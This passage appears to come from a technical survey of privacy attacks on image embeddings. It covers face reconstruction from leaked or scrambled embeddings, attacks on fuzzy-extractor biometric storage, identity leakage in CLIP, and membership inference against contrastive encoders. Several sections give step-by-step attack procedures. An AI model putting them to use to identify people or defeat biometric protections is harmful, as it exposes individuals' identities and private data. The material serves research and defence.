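A face embedding points to a particular person much more directly than a CLIP vector does, because developers train face encoders to tell people apart. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, surveyed face encoders published since 2015 and found that most learn from variants of one task. The network sees photographs labelled by person and learns a reference vector for each person. Let θ_j be the angle between a photograph's embedding and the reference vector of person j. If the photograph shows person y, a typical form of the training lowers

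$$-\log \frac{e^{\,s\cos\theta_y}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where s is a scaling factor. The expression is small when the embedding points towards the right person's vector and away from everyone else's. Pose, lighting and background don't help with this task, so the embedding keeps little of them.

An attacker therefore can't expect to recover the original photograph, but may recover a portrait of the person in it. As with perceptual hashes, it helps the attacker that portraits share a layout. An image generator can supply that layout, so the embedding only has to supply what distinguishes this face from others.

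### When does a reconstruction count as a success?

Researchers usually leave the verdict to a face recognition system. They compute that system's embeddings G of the reconstruction x̂ and of a real photograph x, and count a success if

$$\cos\big(G(\hat{x}),\,G(x)\big) \ge \tau$$

The threshold τ determines the false-accept rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as one person.

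An attacker who wants to log in as the victim needs to fool the attacked system. *LBFTI* (2026), which describes another inversion attack, lists passing that system's check among the attacker's goals. But testing on the attacked system alone overstates how much of the face the attacker has recovered. Many attacks adjust a picture until the attacked encoder returns the right vector, and some of these adjustments exploit quirks of that encoder without making the face look more like the victim.

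In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a simple method to reconstruct faces from the embeddings of ArcFace, a widely used encoder. They then compared each reconstruction with other photographs of the same person. ArcFace accepted 99.6% of the pairs as matches, while three other encoders accepted 61%, 67% and 75%.

A second system may make some of the same mistakes as the first. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh et al., 2025) studied attacks on classifiers, which recognise a fixed list of people, and collected reconstructions that didn't look like the intended person. A second classifier trained on the same photographs still identified 74% to 98% of these failures as that person, but made the same mistake with less than 1% of ordinary photographs of other people. Encoders trained on different photographs probably share fewer mistakes, so the problem may be smaller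 for embeddings. Still, acceptance by a second system is better evidence than acceptance by the first, and recognition by people is better still.

### From a leaked embedding to a portrait

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, assume that the attacker has a leaked embedding and can submit pictures to the encoder that produced it, but can't see how the encoder works. They use IPA-FaceID, a diffusion model that already draws portraits from the embeddings of one particular face encoder. The attacker only has to translate:

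1. The attacker runs public portraits through both the attacked encoder and the generator's own encoder.
2. A small three-layer network learns to turn each portrait's first embedding into its second.
3. The attacker translates the leaked embedding and passes it to the generator, with the prompt "front portrait of a person".

After training, the attack takes 2.6 seconds per picture. Han and colleagues tested it on 1,000 portraits of people who weren't in the training data, and checked the reconstructions with four other recognition systems, each set to a false-accept rate of 1%. For a standard encoder, the systems accepted 99%, 94%, 76% and 66% of the reconstructions. Han and colleagues also attacked four encoders that hide visual information in the photograph before processing it. Average acceptance was still between 68% and 84%, so hiding that information did little to protect the embeddings.

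These figures should be compared with a baseline higher than 1%. When Han and colleagues skipped the translation, so that the generator received an incompatible vector, the four systems still accepted 5% to 8% of the portraits on average. The attack was also less successful on small news photographs from the LFW collection, where the average acceptance rate for the standard encoder fell from 84% to 63%.

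Han and colleagues then attacked embeddings that a service had scrambled before storing them. ArcFace accepted 72% of the reconstructions from one scheme, MLP-Hash, and about 15% from each of two others. MLP-Hash is supposed to scramble each user's embedding differently, but this test used the same scrambling for all users, and the attacker could learn it from its own pictures. The 72% is therefore weak evidence against the scheme as designed.

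### Searching for the right noise

DiffMI, the attack by Wang and colleagues, needs no training for a new encoder. The attacker looks for starting noise that a diffusion model turns into the right face:

1. The attacker collects 1,000 samples of noise that reliably turn into faces. It can reuse these for every victim.
2. It embeds the resulting portraits with the attacked encoder and keeps the three closest to the leaked embedding.
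3. It changes the noise in small steps, using the encoder's gradient, to bring the portrait's embedding closer to the leaked one.
4. It stops when the similarity reaches the highest value found between two real photographs of one person. Further changes would raise the score on the attacked encoder but lower it on others.

Reconstructing one face takes between 98 and 256 seconds. Wang and colleagues average their results over four encoders, always including the attacked one, which raises the averages. For photographs from LFW, the table shows the attacked encoder separately from the other three. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which an encoder matched the reconstruction to a different photograph of the same person.

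| Attacked encoder | Accepted by the attacked encoder | Accepted by the other three, on average | Average as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.6% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| DCTDP | 99.4% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| PartialFace | 98.8% | 79.6% | 84.4% |
| FaceNet | 98.6% | 66.5% | 74.5% |

The encoders score nearly the same in the first column but differ widely in the second. DCTDP and PartialFace were designed to resist inversion, yet the attack recovered least from FaceNet, an ordinary encoder from 2015. Wang and colleagues suspect that being very good at matching faces may make an encoder vulnerable.

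DiffMI's reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings had a structural similarity of only 0.33 with the original photographs, the lowest of the four attacks that Wang and colleagues compared. But DiffMI came within a quarter of a percentage point of the best attack on the identity measure. Judging the reconstructions by pixel scores, as researchers do for inversion of perceptual hashes, would have missed most of this leak.

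Wang and colleagues also asked ten people to judge faces rebuilt from PartialFace embeddings, and they said 71.5% showed the same person as the target photograph. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have said the same about a wrong person. In a second task, participants picked the right person from three candidates about 81% of the time, against 33% by chance. The wrong candidates were fairly similar to the target, so people could recognise many of the rebuilt faces.

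An attacker who can query the encoder but can't obtain gradients needs far more queries. In a test against PartialFace, about 40% of the identities became recognisable to ArcFace after 20,000 queries, and the gains slowed after 100,000.

### Working from scores alone

Some services reveal neither the embedding nor the encoder, only a score for how well a submitted picture matches an enrolled person. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* describes an attack, DarkerBB, that needs nothing else. It builds faces from "eigenfaces", the patterns along which portraits vary most. Any face is roughly an average face μ plus a weighted sum of these patterns:

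$$I(c) = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i e_i$$

The attack uses k = 1,024 patterns, computed from public portraits, and starts from the average face. At each step it picks a random direction u in the space of weights and submits two faces, one a little way along u and one the same distance the other way. If the service returns the scores s₊ and s₋, the attack updates the weights by

$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\,k\,\frac{s_+ - s_-}{2\sigma}\,u$$

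where η sets the size of the step and σ the scale of the random direction. The weights therefore move towards whichever face scored higher, and move further when the difference is larger. After trying ten starts and continuing from the best, the attack uses about 40,000 queries per face.

The test measures how accurately an encoder sorts pairs of photographs into "same person" and "different people" after a reconstruction has replaced one photograph in every same-person pair. Guessing would be right half the time. When ArcFace supplied the scores, ArcFace sorted 99.8% of the LFW pairs correctly and FaceNet sorted 92.2%, compared with 99.2% for FaceNet on real photographs. On a harder collection that pairs frontal and profile views, ArcFace sorted 98.1% correctly and FaceNet sorted 83.2%, compared with 95.7% for FaceNet on real photographs.

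These accuracies may overstate how often FaceNet accepted a reconstruction, because they also count pairs of different people, which are still easy to tell apart. If half the pairs show the same person, as is usual in such benchmarks, FaceNet may have accepted as few as 84% of the reconstructions on LFW and 66% on the harder collection. The test also refits the threshold to pairs that include reconstructions, whereas a real service would keep its own threshold.

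DarkerBB shows the effect of accumulating quirks. The ArcFace score was still rising after 45,000 steps, but FaceNet similarity levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 steps and then began to decline. The attack therefore stops at 20,000 steps.

A limit on queries would stop DarkerBB, though perhaps not an attack that needs fewer queries. If a service accepts raw vectors and returns exact scores, Rahimi and colleagues' follow-up recovers the stored embedding in about 50 queries, and the attacker can then rebuild the face from that embedding.

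Hiding which encoder a service uses offers little protection either, because an attacker can prepare with encoders it can query and then invert an embedding leaked from an unknown one. Shen and colleagues sort face encoders into five families by how their vectors are distributed, and train one inversion network on an encoder from each family. Another network estimates which families a leaked embedding resembles and uses that estimate to weight the five outputs. On seven encoders not used in training, the rate at which other systems accepted the reconstructed faces was on average 40% higher than for earlier attacks.

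### What do CLIP and DINOv2 reveal about identity?

General-purpose encoders are not trained to tell people apart, but their vectors may still help to do so. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the identity-verification company Persona, measures this in two ways. For the first, the researchers used labelled photographs of 320 people to fit a linear map that brings each person's vectors together. They then applied the map to photographs of 80 other people and counted how many same-person pairs were accepted as matches, with the threshold set for a false-accept rate of one in 10,000.

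They also tried to remove identity from the vectors. They averaged the vectors of each person in the training group, which largely cancels out pose and background, and found the r directions in which these averages differ most. If the columns of U_r are those directions, the cleaned vector is

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{Pz}{\lVert Pz\rVert}, \qquad P = I - U_r U_r^{\top}$$

For CLIP, this removes 192 directions. The table gives the share of same-person pairs accepted in two collections of celebrity photographs. SSCD is an encoder for detecting copied images.

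| Encoder | CelebA, original | CelebA, cleaned | VGGFace2, original | VGGFace2, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| ArcFace | 94.0% | – | 79.6% | – |

At this threshold, chance is 0.01%, so CLIP's 19.8% is nearly 2,000 times chance, and even the cleaned vectors' 13.0% is 1,300 times chance. George and colleagues nonetheless describe the leak as minimal and the cleaned vectors as close to chance. If an attacker searched a million CLIP vectors for a person who appears in 20 of them, the search would return about four of the 20 at the rates in the table, along with 100 images of other people. That is far too inaccurate for an identity check, but quite useful to someone willing to look through 104 photographs. With ArcFace, the search would find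 about 19 of the 20.

The percentages are also uncertain. The CelebA test contains only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to confirm a false-accept rate of one in 10,000, and another experiment in the same study gives 7.3% for CLIP on CelebA, not 19.8%. Some of the signal may also come from outside the face. When George and colleagues blurred or revealed parts of the pictures, the surroundings could matter more than the face in general encoders, whereas the face mattered most in ArcFace. Two photographs from one event may therefore match because of the clothes and the backdrop.

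A non-linear probe found more in the original CLIP vectors, accepting 26.9% of same-person pairs on CelebA, but it accepted only 0.5% after the vectors were cleaned. With cleaned vectors, a classifier that sorts everyday pictures by subject still kept 99% of its accuracy for DINOv2 and all of it for CLIP.

They also tested four inversion attacks, including DiffMI. The attacks succeeded on 67% to 100% of ArcFace embeddings. On embeddings from the general encoders, DiffMI almost never succeeded, and the other three attacks succeeded 1% to 9% of the time. Removing the identity directions did not consistently change these success rates, which were 0% to 8.5% afterwards.

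Even these low rates overstate the attack's success, because the threshold for a match was lenient. George and colleagues accepted a reconstruction if its cosine similarity with the target was at least 0.105 in ArcFace or 0.111 in AdaFace, another face encoder. They chose the values at which false accepts and false rejects are equally common. A cosine of 0.105 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, almost a right angle. Wang and colleagues required 0.23 for ArcFace. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions would pass the 0.105 threshold nearly 1% of the time, and two faces probably more often. With a threshold chosen by the same rule, FaceNet matched randomly generated faces in 4.5% of Wang and colleagues' comparisons on CelebA. The successes against CLIP and DINOv2 may therefore be due to chance alone, in which case removing identity directions couldn't reduce them.

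The low threshold also inflates the measured success of the attacks on ArcFace, though the gap between the two kinds of encoder is far too wide to be an artefact. CLIP's 6% for one of the inversion attacks is not comparable with its 19.8% for matching, because the matching test used a much stricter threshold. A CLIP vector seems to hold enough information about a person to help link photographs, but too little for current attacks to reconstruct the face.

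### Storing a secret that only a close face can unlock

A face recognition service can't protect its embeddings by removing identity information, because it needs that information to recognize people. Encrypting the embeddings doesn't help against a thief who copies everything, since the service has to store the key as well. Storing only a cryptographic hash, as websites do for passwords, doesn't work either, because two photographs of one person never give exactly the same embedding, so their hashes would be unrelated.

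A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic tool for such noisy secrets. At enrolment it turns the embedding x into a secret r and a helper value p. Later, anyone with a close enough embedding x′ can recompute the secret:

$$\text{Rep}(x', p) = r \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert x - x'\rVert \le t$$

The service stores p and a hash of the secret r, and lets the user in if the recomputed secret matches. Ideally, a thief who steals both still can't find any vector close to x. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) found in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* that existing schemes for face embeddings don't achieve this.

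Facial-FE, one of these schemes, works by rounding. Suppose an embedding were the single number 7.3. The nearest whole number is 7, so the service stores the offset, −0.3, and a hash of 7.3. A new photograph gives 7.1. Adding the offset gives 6.8, which rounds to 7, and subtracting the offset from 7 gives 7.3, so the hash matches. But the offset reveals that the secret number ends in .3. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, which the scheme rounds in groups to the points of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, and the offsets reveal a great deal about the embedding.

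Prabhakar and colleagues built PIPE, an attack that trains a diffusion model to draw faces from these offsets, and compared it with an older attack, Bob. Each figure is the share of rebuilt CelebA faces that FaceNet, the attacked encoder, accepted as the right person.

| What the service stores | PIPE | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding | 100% | 99.8% |
| Facial-FE with an 8-dimensional lattice | 99.8% | 81.8% |
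| Facial-FE with a 24-dimensional lattice | 65.1% | 19.3% |
| The same, with random lattice points | 66.5% | 0.8% |
| Snapper-FE, their new scheme | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The fourth row shows the risk of judging a defence by old attacks. Bob failed almost completely against random lattice points, but PIPE first subtracts most of the randomness and does as well as before.

Another scheme hides the embedding by adding a random combination of the columns of a public matrix A. It publishes A and y = Ab + x, calculated modulo a number q, and keeps b secret. A thief can find a matrix A₀ for which A₀A = 0, and then

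$$A_0\,y = A_0Ab + A_0x = A_0\,x \pmod q$$

The secret b no longer appears in the equations. In the tested version, x has 180 numbers. One enrolment yields 120 equations, too few to solve for x, but two enrolments by the same person yield 240. Prabhakar and colleagues used this method to recover all 1,000 test embeddings exactly.

Snapper-FE splits the embedding into 21 blocks of 24 numbers, rounds each block to the nearest lattice point and stores a separate hash of each result, with no offset. A new photograph passes if at least four hashes match. PIPE's 0.4% is no better than the 0.9% expected from a stranger's photograph.

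The protection makes the service somewhat less accurate. On CelebA, it recognises 83.5% of genuine users, down from 91.1% with plain embeddings, and wrongly accepts 4.0% of strangers, up from 0.6%. Taking several photographs at each login and using the majority result raises the recognition rate above 92% and lowers the false acceptance rate below 2%. Checking one photograph takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

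PIPE is a weak test of this scheme, however. It received the hashes and their keys as input, and a hash looks random to a neural network even if its input comes from a short list. A thief would do better to guess block values and check them against the hashes. The proof of security assumes that each rounded block is hard to guess, with at least 30 bits of uncertainty per block for the 32-bit hashes in use. Prabhakar and colleagues leave measuring this uncertainty for real faces to future work, but their error rates suggest that the assumption fails. If 4% of pairs of strangers match in at least four of 21 blocks, two strangers must match in an average block at least 0.76% of the time. The most common value in at least one block must therefore belong to at least 0.76% of people, which leaves at most about seven bits of uncertainty.

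A thief with a large collection of faces could hash their blocks with the stolen keys and compare the results with the stored hashes, one block at a time. Each match would reveal the rounded numbers behind a hash, and enough matches would give the thief a rough embedding to invert. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest hashing several blocks together, which would make guessing much harder. But every block in a group would then have to match, so the service would reject more genuine users.

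## Do embeddings reveal which images the encoder was trained on?

Membership inference can mean finding out who is in a database, as a thief does by checking photographs against stolen face hashes. It can also mean finding out whether a developer used a given image to train the encoder, which is much harder.

An attacker who can see a collection's stored vectors and run the encoder can test whether an image is in the collection by embedding it and finding its nearest neighbour. An exact copy has a cosine similarity of practically 1, and most edited copies come close. With a face encoder, another clear photograph of the same person is usually enough to find a match. If the service hides its vectors but shows similarity scores with its search results, the attacker can submit the image and check for a score near 1. A clinic that lets outsiders search its archive by image could thus reveal that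 someone is a patient.

A trained encoder contains no such list of vectors. Each training image changes the encoder's weights slightly, and the developer can then delete the image. The attacker has to find a difference between the encoder's outputs for training images and its outputs for new ones.

### Crops that are too similar

Contrastive training, a common way to train image encoders, can produce such a difference. In each pass over the data, the program makes two altered copies of every image by cropping, flipping or recolouring it at random. Let q and k be the embeddings of two copies of one image, and let each z be the embedding of some other image. A typical form of the training lowers

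$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,k)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,k)/\tau}+\sum_{z}e^{\cos(q,z)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a small constant. The expression is small when q is close to k and far from every z. After hundreds of passes over the same images, the copies of a training image may lie closer together than the copies of a new image do.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, built the first membership attack on contrastive image encoders from this observation:

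1. The attacker splits a collection of its own pictures in two and trains a "shadow" encoder on one half. It therefore knows which pictures are members for that encoder.
2. It makes ten altered copies of each picture, embeds them with the shadow encoder and calculates the cosine similarity of all 45 pairs.
3. It trains a small classifier to tell members from non-members by these 45 numbers, sorted by size.
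4. It calculates the same 45 numbers for the candidate image with the attacked encoder and lets the classifier decide.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on encoders they had trained with MoCo, a contrastive method, for 1,600 passes over 10,000 small images. Half of the images in the test came from the encoder's training set, so guessing would be right half the time. On photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, the classifier was right 86% to 91% of the time, depending on how much the attacker knew about the encoder's training. A threshold on the average of the 45 similarities did nearly as well, at 82% to 87%.

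At its best on CIFAR-10, the attack correctly flagged 93.5% of the members but also flagged about 10% of the non-members. If only one candidate in 1,000 had been in the training set, more than 99% of the images it flagged would be non-members.

### Parts of a picture

Some encoders learn without contrastive training. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and nothing in this task directly pulls the crops of one image together. Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder*, found that EncoderMI was barely better than guessing against an MAE. They had noticed, however, that both kinds of encoder match a part of an object, such as a dog's muzzle, to its place in the picture more sharply when the picture comes from the training set. Their attack, PartCrop, measures this sharpness:

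1. The attacker embeds the whole picture and keeps the separate vectors χ₁, …, χ_N that the encoder produces for N locations in it.
2. It cuts out 128 random crops, each covering 8% to 20% of the picture, and embeds each crop i as one vector p_i.
3. It compares each crop with every location and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

$$v_{ij}=\frac{e^{\chi_j\cdot p_i}}{\sum_{k}e^{\chi_k\cdot p_i}}$$

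4. It measures how far these shares are from an even spread, u_j = 1/N:

$$e_i=\sum_j u_j\log\frac{u_j}{v_{ij}}$$

5. It repeats the comparison with a random spread instead of an even one. This gives two numbers per crop, or 256 per picture, from which a classifier decides.

If a crop matches a few locations strongly and the rest hardly at all, e_i is large. In the main test, the attacker knew half of the training images and half of the non-members, and trained the classifier on them. The table shows each attack's accuracy on the remaining images.

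| Encoder | EncoderMI, CIFAR-100 | PartCrop, CIFAR-100 | EncoderMI, Tiny-ImageNet | PartCrop, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 57.3% | 77.2% | 62.3% | 73.8% |
| DINO | 55.5% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 56.1% |
| MAE | 51.7% | 58.4% | 50.2% | 66.4% |

PartCrop works against all three encoders, but not very well. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, it found 68% of the members while wrongly flagging about 14% of non-members. When the attacker knew no members and trained its classifier on a different image collection, accuracy was between 52% and 63% in 16 of 18 tests. The attack also needs the encoder's vector for every location in the image. A search service that returns one pooled vector per picture would give the attacker only one similarity per crop, not a pattern of similarities across locations.

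Developers can make training images harder to identify by changing how they train the encoder, but this makes the encoder less useful. When Zhu and colleagues trained MoCo with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, PartCrop's accuracy fell to 50%, and the accuracy of a classifier built on the embeddings fell from 44.0% to 23.1% on CIFAR-100. Stopping training halfway lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 2.6 points, but PartCrop was still 74.6% accurate.

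### The length of the vector

Both attacks need many queries per picture. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, use a single embedding of the candidate. As they followed an encoder through its training, they noticed that non-members came to have longer vectors, on average, than members. Their attack, LpLA, measures the length of a vector v as

$$L=\Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

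which is the ordinary length when p = 2. The attacker embeds some pictures that it knows to be members and some that it knows are not, and fits a bell curve to the lengths in each group. Call the curves f_m for members and f_n for non-members. If the candidate was equally likely to be either beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\Pr[\text{member}\mid L]=\frac{f_m(L)}{f_m(L)+f_n(L)}$$

This takes almost no computation, and neither does one possible defence, which is to scale every vector to length 1. Scaling removes the signal for p = 2, but other values of p might still provide some signal, and so might the vector's direction. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on the complete vectors was about as accurate as LpLA.

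Sun and colleagues tested encoders trained with three successive versions of MoCo on 20,000 images each. On CIFAR-100, LpLA was right 49.6% of the time against version 1, 76.5% against version 2 and 96.8% against version 3. The newer versions also produced more useful embeddings on the whole, so they conclude that contrastive encoders trade privacy for performance. Their results for two smaller networks follow this pattern less clearly. In the table, usefulness is the share of new CIFAR-100 images that a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled correctly, and the last column gives the accuracy of the attack that uses complete vectors.

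| Network | MoCo version | Usefulness | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 42.7% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 52.3% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 52.1% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small | 1 | 41.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT-Small | 2 | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Small | 3 | 56.2% | 78.8% |

Better embeddings often leaked more in these tests, but not always. Moving ViT-Small from version 1 to version 2 made its embeddings much more useful without increasing the leak. ResNet-18 leaked more in version 3 than in version 2, although its embeddings were no more useful. A developer who compares training methods may therefore be able to find one that improves the embeddings without increasing the leak.

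Results for the same attack also vary widely between laboratories. Liu and colleagues report that EncoderMI was right up to 91% of the time on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues got 60.8% with a MoCo encoder trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and Sun and colleagues got 49.4% with version 1 of MoCo and 20,000 images. Training set size alone can't explain this, since the encoder trained on 50,000 images leaked more than the one trained on 20,000. The laboratories also used different networks and trained their classifiers on different examples, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well the attack would work on another encoder.

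An attacker who screens many images needs a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members. Sun and colleagues report that at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack finds fewer than 0.4% of members for every encoder in the table above. But they seem to have calculated these figures from the attack's precision instead of measuring them separately, since the figures equal 0.1% multiplied by precision/(1 − precision), apart from rounding. This calculation assumes that the ratio of true to false positives is the same at every threshold. An attack's highest-confidence predictions are usually more reliable than the rest, so the true figures could be much higher.

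### Detecting the dataset instead of the image

Members and non-members may differ in ways unrelated to training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that, in the published tests it examines of large models trained on broad data, simple classifiers can reliably tell members from non-members without querying the model. A successful attack in such a test may therefore reveal nothing about the model.

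The obvious remedy is to draw both groups from the same collection. Zhu and colleagues did this in their main tests, Sun and colleagues did it for the encoders they trained themselves, and Liu and colleagues did it for their CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet encoders. The results of their attacks on encoders released by others are much harder to interpret.

Liu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, whose training images OpenAI has never published. They treated 1,000 pictures from a Google image search as likely members. For non-members, they joined other pictures side by side in pairs, because CLIP was very unlikely to have seen those combinations. EncoderMI was right 66% to 75% of the time, but it may have detected only which pictures were joined. Two random crops of a joined picture may show unrelated scenes, such as a clock and a bus, so their embeddings would differ more than usual whatever CLIP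 had been trained on.

Sun and colleagues tested LpLA on official MoCo encoders by comparing photographs from ImageNet, the training collection, with pictures from CIFAR-100, which are only 32 pixels wide. LpLA was right up to 77.9% of the time. But an encoder trained on neither collection might also give sharp photographs and enlarged thumbnails vectors of different lengths.

The same doubt applies to the best evidence that embeddings reveal more about membership than scores do, which comes from heart recordings. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can tell that a person's electrocardiogram was in an encoder's training data. They compared attackers who see one score per recording, such as a quality rating, with attackers who combine scores from many ten-second stretches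 and attackers who see the embeddings. For contrastive encoders, leakage could reach its maximum when the attacker had the embeddings. Leakage was strongest for small groups of patients or patients from one institution, and much weaker at low false-positive rates when the dataset was large and varied.

The non-members, however, came from different ECG datasets, because hospitals often use nearly all their patients' data for training. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may pick up differences in equipment or processing. An embedding would capture those differences better than a single score does, so the differences could produce the same ranking of attackers. They argue that identifying the hospital a recording came from is a privacy risk. That may be true for patients, but a photographer couldn't use this kind of attack to learn whether a company trained on a particular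 picture.

### Déjà vu memorisation

Another way around the problem is to compare two encoders on the same image instead of two groups of images on one encoder. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, used this design to study whether the background of a training image can reveal the object in front of it. In one example, they took a patch of water from a photograph of a black swan and reconstructed a picture of a black swan from the embedding of that patch alone.

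Many photographs of water contain birds, so an encoder might link the two without having memorised this photograph. The test separates the two explanations as follows:

1. The researchers split ImageNet into three parts. They train encoder A on the first and encoder B, in the same way, on the second. The third part serves as a labelled reference collection.
2. From a training image of encoder A, they cut the largest piece of background that doesn't overlap the labelled object.
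3. They embed this piece with encoder A, find its nearest neighbours in the reference collection, and take the neighbours' most common label as a guess at the missing object.
4. They repeat step 3 with encoder B, which was not trained on the image.

If both encoders lead to the right object, the background probably suggests it. If only encoder A does, it has probably memorised something about the image. For VICReg, a method that trains an encoder to give altered copies of an image similar embeddings, encoder A alone succeeded for more than 15% of the images after 1,000 passes. Encoder B alone succeeded for fewer than 5%, which must be chance. Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training images in this sense. For the 1% of images on which the neighbours agreed most, the guess from encoder A was right nearly 95% of the time.

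The leak can reveal more than the label. For some photographs of badgers, all the neighbours were of the same species as the badger pictured, European or American, although ImageNet's labels don't distinguish the two.

Meehan and colleagues summarise the effect as a déjà vu score, the accuracy with encoder A minus the accuracy with encoder B on each encoder's most confident 20% of guesses. For VICReg, the score grew from under 10 percentage points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. The gap between a classifier's accuracy on training and test images, the usual check for overfitting, barely changed over that period. Scores ranged from 8 to 33 points across training methods and had little relation to how useful the embeddings were.

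Most services would leak less than these scores suggest, because the scores come from the projector, a few extra layers that developers use in training and usually remove afterwards. Embeddings from the layers below had much lower scores, though Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from them. An attacker would also need a piece of the training image that doesn't show the object, which they might have if someone had posted a cropped version of a private photograph. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) adds that the test requires labelled pictures similar to the training data and relies on cropping, which not every training method uses.

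### Encoders trained on the web

No controlled test so far has used a training set close to the size of CLIP's, which has about 400 million captioned pictures. Zhu and colleagues came closest. In their tests, PartCrop was right 66.0% of the time against a MoCo encoder trained on more than a million ImageNet pictures, but only 51.4% of the time against one trained on about 13 million. Accuracy may not fall steadily as the training set grows, because it rose when they went from 1% of ImageNet to all of it. Larger networks also tended to leak more, and web-scale encoders are often larger than the ones in this test. On the other hand, OpenAI trained CLIP for only 32 passes, compared with 1,600 or more in most of the small experiments, and memorisation grew with the number of passes in the déjà vu tests.

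The strongest published figures for a CLIP-type model come from Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*. They attacked OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP whose training data, the LAION-400M collection, is public. CLIP's training pulls a picture's embedding towards that of its caption, so their simplest attack flags pairs with a high cosine similarity. A second attack adds how much the similarity drops when the attacker crops, rotates or recolours the picture. The third needs some pairs that are certainly not members, such as ones posted after the model's release:

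1. The attacker computes the similarities of the known non-members, and their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. It collects other pairs from the web and provisionally labels as members those with a similarity above μ + λσ, where λ sets how strict the selection is.
3. It trains a classifier to tell these presumed members from the known non-members by their picture and caption embeddings.

The table gives the results for one OpenCLIP model. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing.

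| Attack | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.746 | 7.2% |
| Similarity and its drop after changes | 0.763 | 9.4% |
| Classifier trained on known non-members | 0.920 | 72.1% |

The 72.1% is not clear evidence of a serious leak, because the members came from LAION and the non-members from three other collections, including COCO, whose captions were written by paid annotators. The classifier learned from non-members in these same three collections, so it could score well by recognising their style of caption or picture. Even the simplest attack has this problem, because LAION's compilers had used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a low similarity, so members would tend to have high similarities in any good CLIP-type model.

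Ko and colleagues defend the choice as realistic, since an attacker would also have to collect non-members from somewhere else. This describes the attacker's situation fairly, but it doesn't show that the verdicts depend on whether the encoder was trained on an image. Running the third attack on embeddings from an encoder trained without LAION would help test this. If the attack still separated the two groups, it would be detecting which collection an image came from.

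It may be easier to find out whether a web-scale encoder was trained on pictures of a particular person than on a particular picture. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) introduced a test for this, and *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) explains how it works. The attacker gives the model photographs of the person and a list of possible names, and checks which name's embedding is closest to each photograph's. If the closest name is repeatedly the right one, the training data probably included pictures of that person with their name in the caption.

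This evidence is harder to dismiss than a high similarity score, because a person's name can't be read from their face. Names do hint at sex and ethnicity, so the wrong names on the list should suggest the same sex and ethnicity as the correct one. The test can't identify which photographs the developer used, and it would miss people whose pictures appeared in the training data without their names.

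An auditor who runs that test has to send someone's photographs to the company under suspicion. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) presents UMID, which avoids this because it needs only a text description. Like LeakyCLIP, UMID starts from a text and searches for an image embedding that fits it. It repeats the search from several random starting points, then records how well the results fit the text and how much they differ from each other. It flags the text as a member if these two numbers are unusual compared with those for random gibberish. The paper reports that UMID outperforms earlier attacks that use both pictures and text. However, a real name that never appeared in the training data may also score differently from gibberish, because its parts appear in other names that did. A convincing test would compare the names of people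 in the training data with equally ordinary names of people who are not.

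## Can similar images be matched while revealing less, and at what cost?

A service can match images while learning much less than it would from a full hash or embedding. Doing so leads to missed matches, delays and extra network traffic, and some designs protect the client's image only by revealing part of the service's list to the client. The design with the lowest overhead so far is Hua and colleagues' noisy message, in which the client sends a few random bits of its hash after flipping some of them.

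### What do noisy buckets cost?

With nine bits, a flip probability of 0.05 and k = 3, the average bucket held 9.3% of the Twitter hashes. It contained 98% of the near-duplicates within a distance of 32, and over 95% at every threshold Hua and colleagues tried. By chance, 9.0% of unrelated images would have at most two mismatches and 25% would have at most three. The server apparently included only images with fewer than three mismatches, since the average bucket size is close to the first figure.

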